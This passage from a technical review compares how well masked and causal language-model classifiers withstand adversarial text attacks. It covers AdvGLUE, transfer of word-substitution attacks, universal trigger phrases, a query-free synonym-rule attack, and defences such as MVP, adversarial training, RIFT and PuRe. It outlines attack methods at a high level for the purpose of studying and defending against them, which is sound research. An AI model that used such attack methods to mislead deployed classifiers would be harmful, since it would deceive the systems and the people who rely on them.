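| QNLI | 63.6 | 18.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| QQP | 50.7 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 4.9 |

The table doesn't support the claim in Wang and colleagues' summary that around 90% of adversarial examples either change the meaning or mislead people too. About 93 of every 100 word-level examples dropped out, but people rejected only 12 of them. Another 55 failed to fool all three surrogates, which has no bearing on whether they were fair.

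On SST-2, workers saw only about 20 of every 100 TextFooler examples and rejected 63% of those, which fits the earlier doubts about synonym attacks. They rejected only about 22% of the typo-based TextBugger examples they saw.

The distractions and the hand-written examples, 1,760 texts in all, skipped this selection because Wang and colleagues considered them valid by design.

### Scores within the masked family

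Wang and colleagues tested four masked models (BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and DeBERTa) and two close relatives, T5 and ELECTRA. T5 is trained to generate missing stretches of text, and ELECTRA is trained to spot which words a small masked model has replaced. The table gives average scores on ordinary GLUE and on AdvGLUE, then AdvGLUE scores for parts of the test. The last column is the mean score on SST-2, QNLI and QQP.

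| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE | MNLI, matched | RTE | Other three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 85.8 | 33.7 | 28.7 | 40.5 | 33.3 |
| ELECTRA-Large | 93.2 | 41.7 | 14.6 | 23.0 | 56.0 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 91.4 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 45.4 | 53.5 |
| T5-Large | 90.4 | 56.8 | 48.4 | 62.8 | 59.2 |
| ALBERT-XXLarge | 91.9 | 59.2 | 51.8 | 73.0 | 58.3 |
| DeBERTa-Large | 92.7 | 60.9 | 58.4 | 78.9 | 56.6 |

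The four masked models' scores differ by up to 27 points on AdvGLUE but only 7 on GLUE. BERT and RoBERTa share an objective and an architecture, yet they are 16.5 points apart on AdvGLUE. A masked objective is therefore a weak predictor of a model's AdvGLUE score.

ELECTRA's fall from 93.16 to 41.69 is the most striking result, because its pretraining is close to practice at detecting BERT-Attack and might have been expected to help. Its whole deficit relative to RoBERTa comes from the two entailment tasks, MNLI and RTE. On the other three tasks, ELECTRA is 2.5 points ahead of RoBERTa and level with DeBERTa.

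ELECTRA's entailment scores are also suspiciously low, since guessing would give 33% on MNLI and 50% on RTE. Either an attack or a mix-up in the order of the labels could push a model below chance. RTE has two labels, so reversing all of ELECTRA's answers would raise its score from 23% to 77%, close to DeBERTa's. Wang and colleagues don't discuss this explanation, which may be wrong, but until someone checks it, ELECTRA's score of 41.69 is poor evidence about its pretraining.

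The fine-tuning method also made a large difference. Wang and colleagues tested RoBERTa with three methods meant to make models more robust. On RTE, ordinary fine-tuning scored 45.4%, while the three methods scored 39.5% (InfoBERT), 62.2% (FreeLB) and 70.4% (SMART), a range of 31 points from the same pretrained model. The differences were much smaller when averaged over all tasks, with the three methods scoring between 46.0 and 53.7 against 50.2 for ordinary fine-tuning.

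### The penalty for resembling a surrogate

The selection for transfer means that AdvGLUE doesn't measure ordinary accuracy under attack. For the selected texts, a model $f$ receives the score

$$A(f)=P\big(f(x')=y \,\big|\, s_1(x')\neq y,\; s_2(x')\neq y,\; s_3(x')\neq y\big),$$

where $x'$ is an altered text, $y$ its label, and $s_1,s_2,s_3$ are the surrogates. Each surrogate would score exactly zero on these texts, however robust it was.

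Suppose a surrogate and two other models each misclassify 30 of 100 altered texts. The first model shares 24 of its errors with the surrogate, and the second shares 9. On the 30 texts the surrogate misclassified, the first model's accuracy is 20% and the second's is 70%, although the two are equally robust across all 100.

This penalty may affect BERT and RoBERTa because the tested versions differed from the surrogates only in their random fine-tuning seeds. RoBERTa scores one point higher than T5 on GLUE but 6.6 points lower on AdvGLUE, as one would expect if the penalty were real. But changing the seed alone raised RoBERTa's score from zero to over 50% on most kinds of word edit, which means many of the failures come from one fine-tuning run rather than from the pretrained model.

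Wang and colleagues answer the concern by pointing out that ELECTRA scored below RoBERTa even though it wasn't a surrogate. This shows at most that the texts can fool models other than the surrogates, not that they disadvantage all models equally. ELECTRA's lower score may also have another cause.

The texts that did not go through the selection are a better check. DeBERTa leads RoBERTa by 24 points on numerical reasoning items from the stress tests and by 19 on Jia and Liang's decoys (though there are only 57 of these), compared with 7 to 18 points on the five kinds of word edit. So the penalty probably doesn't explain most of DeBERTa's lead. To confirm this, researchers would have to generate examples from one surrogate of every family, or run a new attack on each victim.

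### Causal models on AdvGLUE and its successor

AdvGLUE's developers tested neither XLNet nor a GPT-type model, and left large autoregressive models to future work. Wizwand's *Adversarial Robustness on AdvGLUE (test)*, a web page that collects benchmark results, lists six scores dated February 2026 for causal models after further training. Three versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B score between 74.9 and 76.7, and three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B score between 44.7 and 50.3. The best Qwen and Llama versions had the same kind of training but score 26 points apart, nearly as large a gap as the one between BERT and DeBERTa. These results suggest that causal models vary as much as masked ones, but they are second-hand and lack clean accuracies, so they can't establish that Qwen is more robust than BERT.

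Other recent work uses AdvGLUE++, which *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes as an extension with more examples aimed at newer models. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), a study of compressed language models, measures the drop in accuracy on three of its tasks:

$$\Delta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbb{I}[f(x_i)=y_i]-\mathbb{I}[f(x_i^{\text{adv}})=y_i]\Big).$$

Here each altered text $x_i^{\text{adv}}$ is paired with its own original $x_i$. The GLUE and AdvGLUE averages in the table above come from different sets of texts, so the difference between them reflects both the attack and the selection of texts. The paired drop also has a weakness, because it is close to zero for a model that guesses.

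Prompting makes comparison with BERT even harder. A fine-tuned BERT has trained on 392,702 labelled MNLI pairs, while a prompted model may get only a short description of the task. If the prompted model misapplies the label "neutral", its score will be low with or without an attack. A high score is equally hard to interpret, because a causal model with 7 billion weights is about twenty times the size of BERT-Large, and nobody used a causal model as the target when searching for AdvGLUE's word edits.

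Newer models may also have been trained on the answers. AdvGLUE's 738 development examples have been public since 2021. *aiXamine* (2025), a safety test suite for large language models, uses 576 AdvGLUE items, which probably come from this public set. The hidden test set carries some of this risk too, because most of it derives from GLUE's public development texts, and the word edits change at most 15% of the words. A model that had memorised an original review and its label might recognise the altered version.

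*Generalizing Trust* (2025) deliberately trains models on 40% of AdvGLUE++ and tests them on another 20%. This is a sensible way to study robust training, but the scores aren't comparable with those of a BERT model trained only on ordinary GLUE. Fine-tuning causal models as classifiers on the same data as BERT avoids most of these problems.

### Which differences block transfer

AdvGLUE keeps only examples that transfer, so it can't show why they transfer. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2021) studied this with 63 models in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*. Sixty were convolutional or recurrent networks, covering every combination of three architectures, six kinds of input and several depths. The inputs were single letters, whole words with one of four sets of word vectors, or words and letters together with vectors from ELMo. The other three were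 BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

The team attacked each model on 1,000 film-review sentences (MR) and 1,000 AG News texts, using the greedy WordNet attack PWWS and a genetic search. They drew 500 of each model's successful examples and tested the other models on them. The transfer rate $r(s,t)$ is the share of examples made on source $s$ that target $t$ misclassifies.

Some target models are easy to fool whichever model the attack was built on. To allow for this, Yuan and colleagues trained each target twice with different seeds and measured transfer between the two copies. Suppose this base rate is 90% for one model and 60% for another, and attacks from a third model transfer to them at rates of 70% and 50%. These rates are 20 and 10 points below the base rates, so the second model's weaknesses are closer to the third model's, even though its transfer rate is lower.

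The table shows the average gap in percentage points when source and target differ in only one factor. A larger gap means the factor blocks more transfer.

| Factor | AG News, greedy | AG News, genetic | MR, greedy | MR, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | 28.6 | 3.0 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Word vectors | 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Depth | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

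Tokenization ranks first in every column, which is the study's main finding. Under the genetic attack, however, no factor matters much, and Yuan and colleagues don't explain why.

The effect of tokenization is partly mixed with that of pretraining, because every network that read words and letters together used ELMo's pretrained vectors. The comparison between words and letters is cleaner because neither needs pretrained vectors. With the greedy attack on AG News, examples made on word-based networks with randomly initialised vectors fooled the same kind of network 45.7% of the time and letter-based networks 21.4% of the time. Examples made on letter-based networks fooled other letter-based networks 38.6% of the time and the word-based networks 26.1% of the time. Tokenization therefore seems to affect how well attacks transfer, but this evidence only covers reading words instead of letters.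 The study doesn't isolate the difference between BERT's WordPiece and XLNet's SentencePiece, which both produce word fragments.

In the same setting, examples made on the three BERT-type models fooled recurrent LSTMs 35.7% of the time, while examples made on LSTMs fooled the BERT-type models only 19.0% of the time. Yuan and colleagues suggest that pretraining and the use of word fragments protect BERT, and they observed that the BERT-type models relied on more words. Of the three, those with more pretraining data withstood transferred examples better.

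The pool included no causal or permutation language models. Its only part with autoregressive pretraining was ELMo, which supplied input vectors to other networks instead of acting as a classifier.

### An ensemble that needs no access to the victim

Yuan and colleagues then looked for a small group of models whose weaknesses cover everyone else's. Their genetic algorithm searches for the set $S$ that maximises

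$$f(S)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\;\max_{s\in S,\,s\neq t}\;\min_{a\in A} r(s,t,a),$$

where $T$ is the pool and $A$ the two attacks. For each target, the formula takes the member of $S$ whose examples transfer best, judged by its weaker attack. The final attack runs against the averaged outputs of the chosen models. Beyond six members, additional models helped less and less. All of the six-model groups that the algorithm picked included RoBERTa, and none included BERT or ALBERT.

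The team derived a list of replacement rules from such a group. A program tries every permitted synonym for every word in the training texts and records how far each swap moves the group's prediction away from the correct label. It then averages the results for each combination of label, word and replacement. An attacker can apply the strongest rules to a new text without querying the victim model.

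With up to 30% of the words changed, the rules fooled the 63 models on 69.0% of AG News texts on average, compared with 69.1% for PWWS, which needed 176 queries per text. The 63 models include the six that produced the rules. The rules fooled BERT less often, on 33.0% of AG News texts and 58.3% of film reviews. Some of the rules are unfair. One of the examples that fooled every model changed "President Bush" to "Chairman Bush".

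The rules work partly because of the fine-tuning data. Yuan and colleagues made a second list of rules without a neural network, using word counts to measure how strongly each word is associated with each label. These rules fooled BERT on 19.7% of AG News texts and 45.1% of film reviews. Word counts alone therefore account for well over half of the effect on BERT, and models with different pretraining can learn the same associations when they train on the same labelled texts.

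XLNet appears once, as a victim model that was not used to make the rules. On SNLI, the rules fooled it 68.4% of the time, compared with 72.4% and 73.8% for two older entailment models without its kind of pretraining. Permutation training evidently gave XLNet little protection here. This test included no masked victim model, so its results can't be used to rank XLNet against BERT.

### Self-attention and recurrence

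BERT's resistance to adversarial examples built on recurrent networks could come from its architecture instead of its pretraining. Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the two in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*. They compared BERT with an LSTM and a three-layer BERT without pretraining, on 100 Yelp reviews that all three models classified correctly. Each attack replaced one word.

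| Attack | LSTM | BERT | BERT without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms from a list | 27% | 6% | 15% |
| Word chosen by attention weight | 62% | 17% | 35% |
| Greedy, any word | 79% | 52% | 53% |
| Greedy, similar sentence vector | 78% | 50% | 53% |

Even without pretraining, the self-attention model was harder to fool than the LSTM. Pretraining helped against the two weaker attacks and made almost no difference against the greedy ones. The small model also had fewer layers, so its results don't perfectly isolate the effect of pretraining.

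Many of the greedy attack's successes weren't fair, because people often didn't give the altered text its original label either. In examples from a more careful version of the attack, people chose the original label 68.8% of the time for those made against BERT and only 52.1% for those made against the LSTM, which is close to guessing. As a rough correction, multiplying the success rates by these percentages lowers them to 34% for BERT and 41% for the LSTM, and the gap shrinks from 28 points to 7.

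Hsieh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. In a self-attention layer, the score that token $i$ assigns to token $j$ is

$$s_{ij}=x_i^{\top}W^Q(W^K)^{\top}x_j,$$

where the $x$'s are token vectors and the $W$'s are learned matrices. If an attacker changes $x_j$ by $\Delta x$, every other token has only one score that changes, and it changes by $x_i^{\top}W^Q(W^K)^{\top}\Delta x$. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular, so this product is usually small. For vectors spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions and a change no longer than $\delta$, its expected size is at most $C\delta/\sqrt d$, where $C$ depends on the matrices. A simple recurrent network computes $z_i=\sigma(Ax_i+Bz_{i-1})$, so a change in one word reaches every later state.

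The bound covers only the attention scores in a single layer. The altered word still contributes its own vector to the weighted sum, later layers spread the change, and real token vectors aren't evenly distributed. Even so, BERT was more stable than the LSTM when measured. One altered word changed BERT's vectors by 56% of their length on average, compared with 83% for the LSTM. XLNet and GPT also use self-attention, so if the argument is right, they should share this advantage, and BERT's lead over recurrent networks is no reason to prefer masked pretraining.

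### Trigger phrases and shared vectors

A universal trigger is a short phrase that pushes almost any text towards a chosen wrong label. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, a different team from BERT-Attack's, put three words in front of each text. They looked for the phrase $t$ that minimises the average loss for the target label $\tilde y$,

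$$\min_t\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}(t\oplus x,\tilde y)\big],$$

where $t\oplus x$ is the text with the phrase in front. Gradients indicate which words to try, so this is a white-box search. The victims were an LSTM, a convolutional network and a single self-attention layer. Each used random vectors or frozen ones from GloVe, FastText or BERT.

Li and colleagues measure transfer by dividing a trigger's success on a new victim by the success of a trigger made for that victim. On Yelp, triggers made on the LSTM with BERT's vectors scored 0.67 and 0.70 on the other two BERT-vector networks, and no more than 0.37 on any GloVe or FastText network. Triggers from the FastText LSTM scored 0.80 and 0.42 on the other FastText networks, but at most 0.20 on GloVe networks. On SST-2, GloVe and FastText triggers worked almost equally well on each other's networks and hardly at all on those with BERT's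 vectors.

Yuan found that architecture mattered more than word vectors. Li and colleagues call their result the opposite, but the two conflict less than that suggests. Yuan's word-vector factor covers only vectors for whole words, and the highest transfer rate between any two groups in that study, 67.9%, was between networks that shared ELMo's pretrained vectors. In Li's experiment, the networks with BERT's vectors also shared BERT's tokenizer, so the sharpest division in the results separates networks by tokenizer as well as by vectors. The networks with FastText and GloVe vectors read the same whole words, though, so the gap between them on Yelp must come from the vectors.

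As with typos, ALBERT could help separate the tokenizer's effect from the objective's, since it has BERT's objective and XLNet's type of tokenizer. If examples made on ALBERT fooled XLNet more often than BERT, after correcting for each victim's base rate, the tokenizer would be the more likely reason they transferred.

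## Keeping the pretraining head: the same models fine-tuned in two ways

Almost all the classifiers in the attacks described so far had a new, randomly initialized output layer in place of the pretraining head. An attack on such a classifier tests the new layer and the fine-tuning as well as the pretrained network. *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (Raman, Maini and colleagues, 2023) compares the same pretrained models fine-tuned with and without a new layer. The method without one, Model-tuning Via Prompts (MVP), keeps the pretraining head and has the model predict a word that stands for the label.

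### One review, two classifiers

When RoBERTa-Base classifies the review "a slow but moving film" by the usual method, the new layer reads only the final vector of the classification token, a list of 768 numbers. This layer has two matrices. The first turns the 768 numbers into 768 others, and the second turns those into one score per label. With two labels, the matrices contain about 591,000 weights, which start at random values. BERT's new layer has only the second matrix, with 1,536 weights.

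MVP adds a short template to the review, such as "The statement is" followed by a mask token. The pretraining head scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the gap, and MVP compares only the words that stand for labels, here "positive" and "negative". It repeats this with four templates and averages the scores. If $\ell_a(x_t)$ is the score of word $a$ when review $x$ comes with template $t$, and $A_c$ is the set of words for label $c$, the label's score is

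$$s_c(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal T}\;\max_{a\in A_c}\ell_a(x_t),$$

where $\mathcal T$ is the set of templates. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that "positive" scores 6.0, 5.2, 4.9 and 5.5 with the four templates, and "negative" scores 4.1, 5.6, 3.9 and 4.4. The second template favours "negative", but the averages are 5.4 and 4.5, so the answer is "positive". Fine-tuning adjusts all the weights on the full training set, as in the usual method.

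GPT-2 reads only from left to right, so its templates all come after the text and stop where the label word should follow.

### BERT and RoBERTa

Raman and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts per dataset and averaged the results over three training runs. The attacks could change at most 10% of the words in a text, or 30% on AG News. This limit partly explains why BERT kept 37.5% accuracy on AG News under TextFooler, compared with 12.5% in Jin and colleagues' tests. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, DBPedia14 sorts texts into 14 topics, and MRPC asks whether two sentences are paraphrases. Each cell shows accuracy with a new layer, then with MVP.

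| Model and dataset | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 91.9 → 91.7 | 38.3 → 44.6 | 60.4 → 65.1 | 68.7 → 75.9 | 39.2 → 45.6 |
| BERT, AG News | 93.7 → 93.7 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 58.9 → 66.0 | 78.1 → 82.1 | 76.8 → 81.5 |
| BERT, BoolQ | 71.1 → 71.4 | 21.8 → 31.1 | 36.8 → 44.4 | 55.7 → 60.1 | 55.1 → 60.1 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 93.6 → 93.9 | 40.2 → 46.9 | 65.4 → 69.8 | 70.3 → 78.1 | 45.2 → 50.5 |
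| RoBERTa, AG News | 94.5 → 94.3 | 42.9 → 51.5 | 61.8 → 68.7 | 79.1 → 85.3 | 76.8 → 82.7 |
| RoBERTa, BoolQ | 80.6 → 82.0 | 28.2 → 42.9 | 38.3 → 46.8 | 48.1 → 61.5 | 42.9 → 51.6 |
| RoBERTa, DBPedia14 | 97.3 → 97.0 | 43.8 → 57.2 | 68.7 → 77.2 | 72.4 → 80.6 | 65.7 → 74.3 |
| RoBERTa, MRPC | 87.9 → 88.4 | 41.5 → 44.8 | 50.2 → 56.6 | 61.1 → 68.8 | 51.7 → 57.3 |

MVP raises accuracy under attack in every comparison and barely changes clean accuracy. On the three datasets that both models share, the average gain under attack is 6.3 points for BERT and 8.1 for RoBERTa. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa, when both are fine-tuned with a new layer, raises average accuracy under attack on those datasets by only 1.0 point. In these tests, the choice of fine-tuning method affected accuracy under attack far more than RoBERTa's extra text and longer pretraining did.

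Some of the remaining errors may arise because the attack changed the correct answer or made it unclear. Graduate students labelled 167 altered BoolQ texts that had fooled RoBERTa with MVP and adversarial training, along with 83 unaltered texts. They gave the original answer for 74% of the altered texts and 85% of the unaltered ones.

### GPT-2

The causal model also improves. In this table, "adversarial training" means making small changes to the word vectors during fine-tuning, as explained later in this section.

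| GPT-2 version | BoolQ: clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | AG News: clean | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New layer | 61.0 | 20.2 | 24.9 | 93.7 | 27.6 | 58.2 |
| New layer, adversarial training | 60.5 | 22.0 | 31.8 | 92.4 | 39.6 | 61.3 |
| MVP | 72.5 | 28.7 | 38.3 | 93.8 | 31.4 | 61.0 |
| MVP, adversarial training | 71.8 | 30.1 | 41.2 | 93.7 | 44.0 | 64.4 |

Part of GPT-2's rise from 20.2% to 28.7% on BoolQ under TextFooler comes from doing the task better. With a new layer, GPT-2 scored only 61.0% on unaltered yes-or-no questions, so it had learned little of the task. MVP raised that to 72.5%. The new-layer classifier kept 33% of its clean accuracy under attack. If the MVP classifier had kept the same share, it would have scored 24.0%, so better task performance accounts for a bit less than half of the gain.

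AG News is a fairer comparison because the clean scores are equal. On it, MVP added 3.8 points for GPT-2 under TextFooler and 2.8 under TextBugger, less than half of what it added for BERT and RoBERTa. Adversarial training with a new layer helped GPT-2 more than MVP did, at least under TextFooler, whereas MVP helped more for the two masked models. Even with MVP, GPT-2 scored below BERT with a new layer under TextFooler (31.4% against 37.5%). Raman and colleagues did not test XLNet.

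### Random weights, templates or the pretraining task?

Raman and colleagues give two main reasons for the gain. The first is that MVP doesn't add a random layer, which earlier work on image models had suggested distorts pretrained features because its first corrections to the network are more or less arbitrary. The second is that filling a gap resembles pretraining, so fine-tuning has to change the network less. They tested both explanations on RoBERTa by building versions between the usual classifier and MVP. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler.

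| RoBERTa version | BoolQ | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Usual classifier, two random matrices | 28.2 | 42.9 |
| Without the large matrix | 37.4 | 46.7 |
| Pretraining head on the classification token, no template | 36.5 | 47.2 |
| Small matrix trained first, then the whole network | 37.5 | 46.5 |
| The same with the large random matrix put back | 33.9 | 44.2 |
| MVP, one template | 35.9 | 48.6 |
| MVP, four templates | 42.9 | 51.5 |
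| MVP, four templates, unrelated label words | 42.1 | 50.3 |

There is good evidence that the large random matrix hurts performance. Removing it raises the BoolQ score by 9.2 points, and putting it back into the version in the fourth row lowers the score by 3.6.

The case for the pretraining task is weaker than Raman and colleagues suggest. They point out that MVP beats the classifier without the large matrix, but that comparison uses MVP with four templates. With a single template, MVP scored between 35.9% and 38.5% on BoolQ, depending on the template, and the average of 37.2% is no better than the 37.4% for the classifier without the large matrix. On AG News, one template leads by about two points, with standard deviations above one. Most of MVP's remaining advantage for RoBERTa therefore comes from averaging four predictions, which an ordinary classifier could also do. (Four templates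 make prediction about 45% slower than one.)

The wording of the answers and the template hardly matters either. Using "jack" and "john" as the two BoolQ answers lowered the score by less than one point. With the meaningless template "Ruby emerald", followed by the mask token, the model scored 36.8%, as much as with a sensible one.

Raman and colleagues also fine-tuned a RoBERTa without pretraining, and MVP lost its advantage. MVP scored 11.7% on BoolQ and 12.2% on AG News, while the usual classifier scored 14.8% and 13.4%. They take this as support for the pretraining-task explanation. But the feature-distortion explanation predicts the same result, because a network without pretraining has no pretrained features for a randomly initialized layer to distort.

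BERT's results give some support for the role of the pretraining task. BERT's usual classifier never had the large random matrix, yet MVP still raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News by 8.8 points. RoBERTa without that matrix was only 4.8 points behind MVP. The study has no single-template result for BERT, so it is unclear how much of BERT's gain comes from averaging.

With the usual classifier, the untrained RoBERTa reached 89.5% accuracy on clean AG News text, five points below the pretrained model. Under TextFooler, its accuracy fell to 13.4%, while the pretrained model's fell to 42.9%. Masked pretraining evidently adds a lot of robustness, and the usual way of fine-tuning loses part of it. The same may be true of causal pretraining, but there was no untrained GPT-2 for comparison.

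When a pretrained model seems weak in a comparison between model families, part of that weakness can come from fine-tuning. BERT and RoBERTa have different standard classification layers, so even comparing them with identical data and attacks doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. MVP helps both a causal model and two masked models, so its success isn't evidence for either pretraining objective over the other.

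### Training on attacks

Adversarial training tries to build robustness into the weights by training on the worst version of each text. In general form, it looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\hat x\in B(x)}\mathcal{L}(\theta,\hat x,y)\Big],$$

where $B(x)$ contains the permitted versions of text $x$, $y$ is its label, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. There are two common ways to approximate the inner maximum.

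The first changes the input text. A program runs an attack such as TextFooler on the training texts and adds the altered copies to the training set with their original labels. This is slow because each altered copy takes many queries to the model. In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025; not the AdvGLUE team) fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 with up to four altered copies of each text. Robustness improved with more copies, then levelled off at around three or four.

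The second way leaves the words alone and changes their embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. With $e$ for these vectors, one step is

$$e'=e+\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2},\qquad g=\nabla_e\mathcal{L}.$$

The gradient $g$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the perturbation. Computing the perturbation takes one extra backward pass per training step. The resulting $e'$ usually doesn't match any actual word, so the model trains on inputs that an attacker couldn't enter as text.

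For adversarial training, Raman and colleagues used a single step with a limit of 1 and left the template's vectors unchanged. With a new layer, RoBERTa's accuracy under attack averaged 53.3% over the three main datasets, and adversarial training raised it to 58.1%. With MVP, it averaged 61.4%, and adversarial training raised it to 67.7%. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.7 points with the new layer and 0.9 with MVP.

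Stronger training costs much more. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, also worked on the vectors, but built each altered word as a mixture of the vectors of its possible substitutes. Their loss adds a heavy penalty when the prediction for the altered text $\hat x$ differs from the prediction for the original:

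$$-\log q(y\mid x)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,q(\cdot\mid\hat x)\big).$$

Here $q$ gives the classifier's probabilities, KL measures how much two probability distributions differ, and $\beta$ is 10 on IMDB and 5 on SNLI. The next table includes the proposed remedy, RIFT. The two attacks are a genetic search and PWWS, both limited to a fixed list of substitute words.

| Model and dataset | Fine-tuning | Clean | Genetic | PWWS |
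|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, IMDB | Ordinary | 94.9 | 42.1 | 45.6 |
| | Adversarial | 80.1 | 70.3 | 63.3 |
| | RIFT | 84.2 | 73.5 | 66.3 |
| BERT, SNLI | Ordinary | 89.2 | 40.1 | 19.4 |
| | Adversarial | 79.4 | 75.7 | 72.9 |
| | RIFT | 80.5 | 77.5 | 74.3 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | Ordinary | 91.3 | 43.4 | 20.4 |
| | Adversarial | 87.1 | 82.6 | 79.9 |
| | RIFT | 87.9 | 83.5 | 81.1 |

On IMDB, RoBERTa's accuracy rose 28 points under the genetic attack but fell 15 points on ordinary reviews. BERT's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell at least as much, from 93.1% to either 78.1% or 74.6% (the paper gives both figures). Few people who run a review classifier would accept that trade-off. The gains also somewhat overstate the defence's robustness, because it trained the models on the same range of substitutes that the attackers used.

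### Forgetting what pretraining taught

Dong and colleagues blame part of the loss on catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier learning as it learns a new task. In their experiments, the fine-tuned weights moved further from the pretrained ones as adversarial training went on, and further still when they raised $\beta$. They argue that altered texts are unlike anything in the pretraining text, so adapting to them overwrites general features of language that would have helped against the attack.

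RIFT (Robust Informative Fine-Tuning) keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model and uses it throughout training. The program takes a batch of $N$ texts with the same label. For each text, the model in training produces a vector $\hat s_i$ from the altered version, and the frozen copy produces $t_i$ from the original. An extra loss rewards the model when $\hat s_i$ is a better match for its own $t_i$ than for those of the other texts:

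$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{info}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{f(\hat s_i,t_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{f(\hat s_i,t_j)}}-\log N.$$

The function $f$ scores how well two vectors match. Minimising this loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the two models' vectors, given the label. The restriction to one label matters because the extra loss pushes the texts in a batch apart, which could interfere with grouping them by label if the batch mixed favourable and unfavourable reviews. When Dong and colleagues dropped the restriction, accuracy under attack fell by 0.7 to 2.2 points.

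RIFT improves on plain adversarial training under attack in every setting, and usually on clean text too, which supports the idea that the model was losing something useful. But it adds only 0.9 to 3.2 points under attack, while adversarial training adds 18 to 60. Either forgetting is a minor part of the problem or RIFT recovers little of what the model forgets. The study also doesn't show how much robustness ordinary fine-tuning erases, because Dong and colleagues report only clean accuracy for RIFT's extra loss without adversarial training (a gain of about 0.3 points on IMDB). They didn't test any causal models.

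### Defences of 2025

Adversarial training looks weaker in a larger comparison. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, tested seven existing defences and one of their own on six datasets. On SST-2, TextFooler reduced an undefended BERT's accuracy to 6.6%, and three kinds of adversarial training on embeddings raised this to only 8.6–10.7%. These methods took 2.2 to 10.2 times as long to train as an undefended RoBERTa. BERT's 6.6% is far below the 38.3% in Raman and colleagues' table, probably because Wang and Lin used the attack's default settings, without the 10% limit on changed words.

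Their own defence, TTSO++, did far better, with 43.3% for BERT and 48.9% for RoBERTa and almost no change in clean accuracy or training time. During training, it divides the classifier's scores by a temperature $T$ of about 10 before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

It also adjusts $T$ slightly for each text according to how uncertain the model is.

A gain this large from such a simple change needs checking. To give a label 95% probability at $T=10$, the classifier needs a gap of about 29 between the two scores. If it later runs without dividing the scores by 10, the same gap gives a probability that differs from 1 by less than one part in a trillion. TextFooler ranks words by how much they change this probability, so it would hardly be able to tell them apart. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that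 extreme confidence can disrupt an attack's search in this way, and that some apparent gains from adversarial training largely disappear once the tester rescales the scores. The same paper proposes raising the temperature during training as a real defence, so the gain in Wang and Lin's benchmark may be partly or wholly genuine. Repeating the attacks on rescaled scores would show how much of it is. Raman and colleagues didn't run this check on MVP either.

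The benchmark covers only masked models and BGE-M3, an embedding model. Wang and Lin left out generative models because Llama 3 and Phi-3 did worse on clean text in preliminary tests. But causal models can be accurate on clean text. In a paper that shares two authors with the benchmark, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OPT and Qwen2.5 to over 92% accuracy on SST-2.

Their defence, PuRe, is the one 2025 result here that covers both families. It takes the final vectors of all the tokens in a text as the rows of a matrix $X$, finds the direction $v_1$ that accounts for most of their size, and removes it:

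$$X\leftarrow X-(Xv_1)v_1^{\top}.$$

An attention step with no weights of its own then combines the vectors, and the classifier takes their average as input. Wang and colleagues suppose that the dominant direction mostly reflects frequent words and gives attackers an easy target. The table shows accuracy on SST-2 before and after adding PuRe.

| Model | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
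| BERT-Base | 92.1 → 90.9 | 6.3 → 30.4 | 30.4 → 47.2 | 13.8 → 36.0 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 94.8 → 93.0 | 5.9 → 16.1 | 33.1 → 42.8 | 14.6 → 23.5 |
| OPT, 125 million weights | 92.5 → 86.4 | 4.6 → 13.7 | 28.5 → 35.4 | 12.6 → 21.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 494 million weights | 93.5 → 91.4 | 5.7 → 9.1 | 34.7 → 34.3 | 16.9 → 16.9 |

Removing the direction accounts for only part of PuRe's robustness. For BERT under TextFooler, the removal alone gives 10.3% accuracy, the attention step alone 16.1%, and both together 30.4%. PuRe also benefits from estimating $v_1$ with a fast method that uses random numbers. On MRPC, accuracy under TextFooler was 2.3% for an ordinary BERT, 3.9% for PuRe with an exact calculation, and 17.2% for PuRe with the random method. The randomness makes the victim's answers less reliable for an attacker who compares them query by query. An attacker might get around this by repeating each query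 and averaging the answers, but Wang and colleagues didn't test that.

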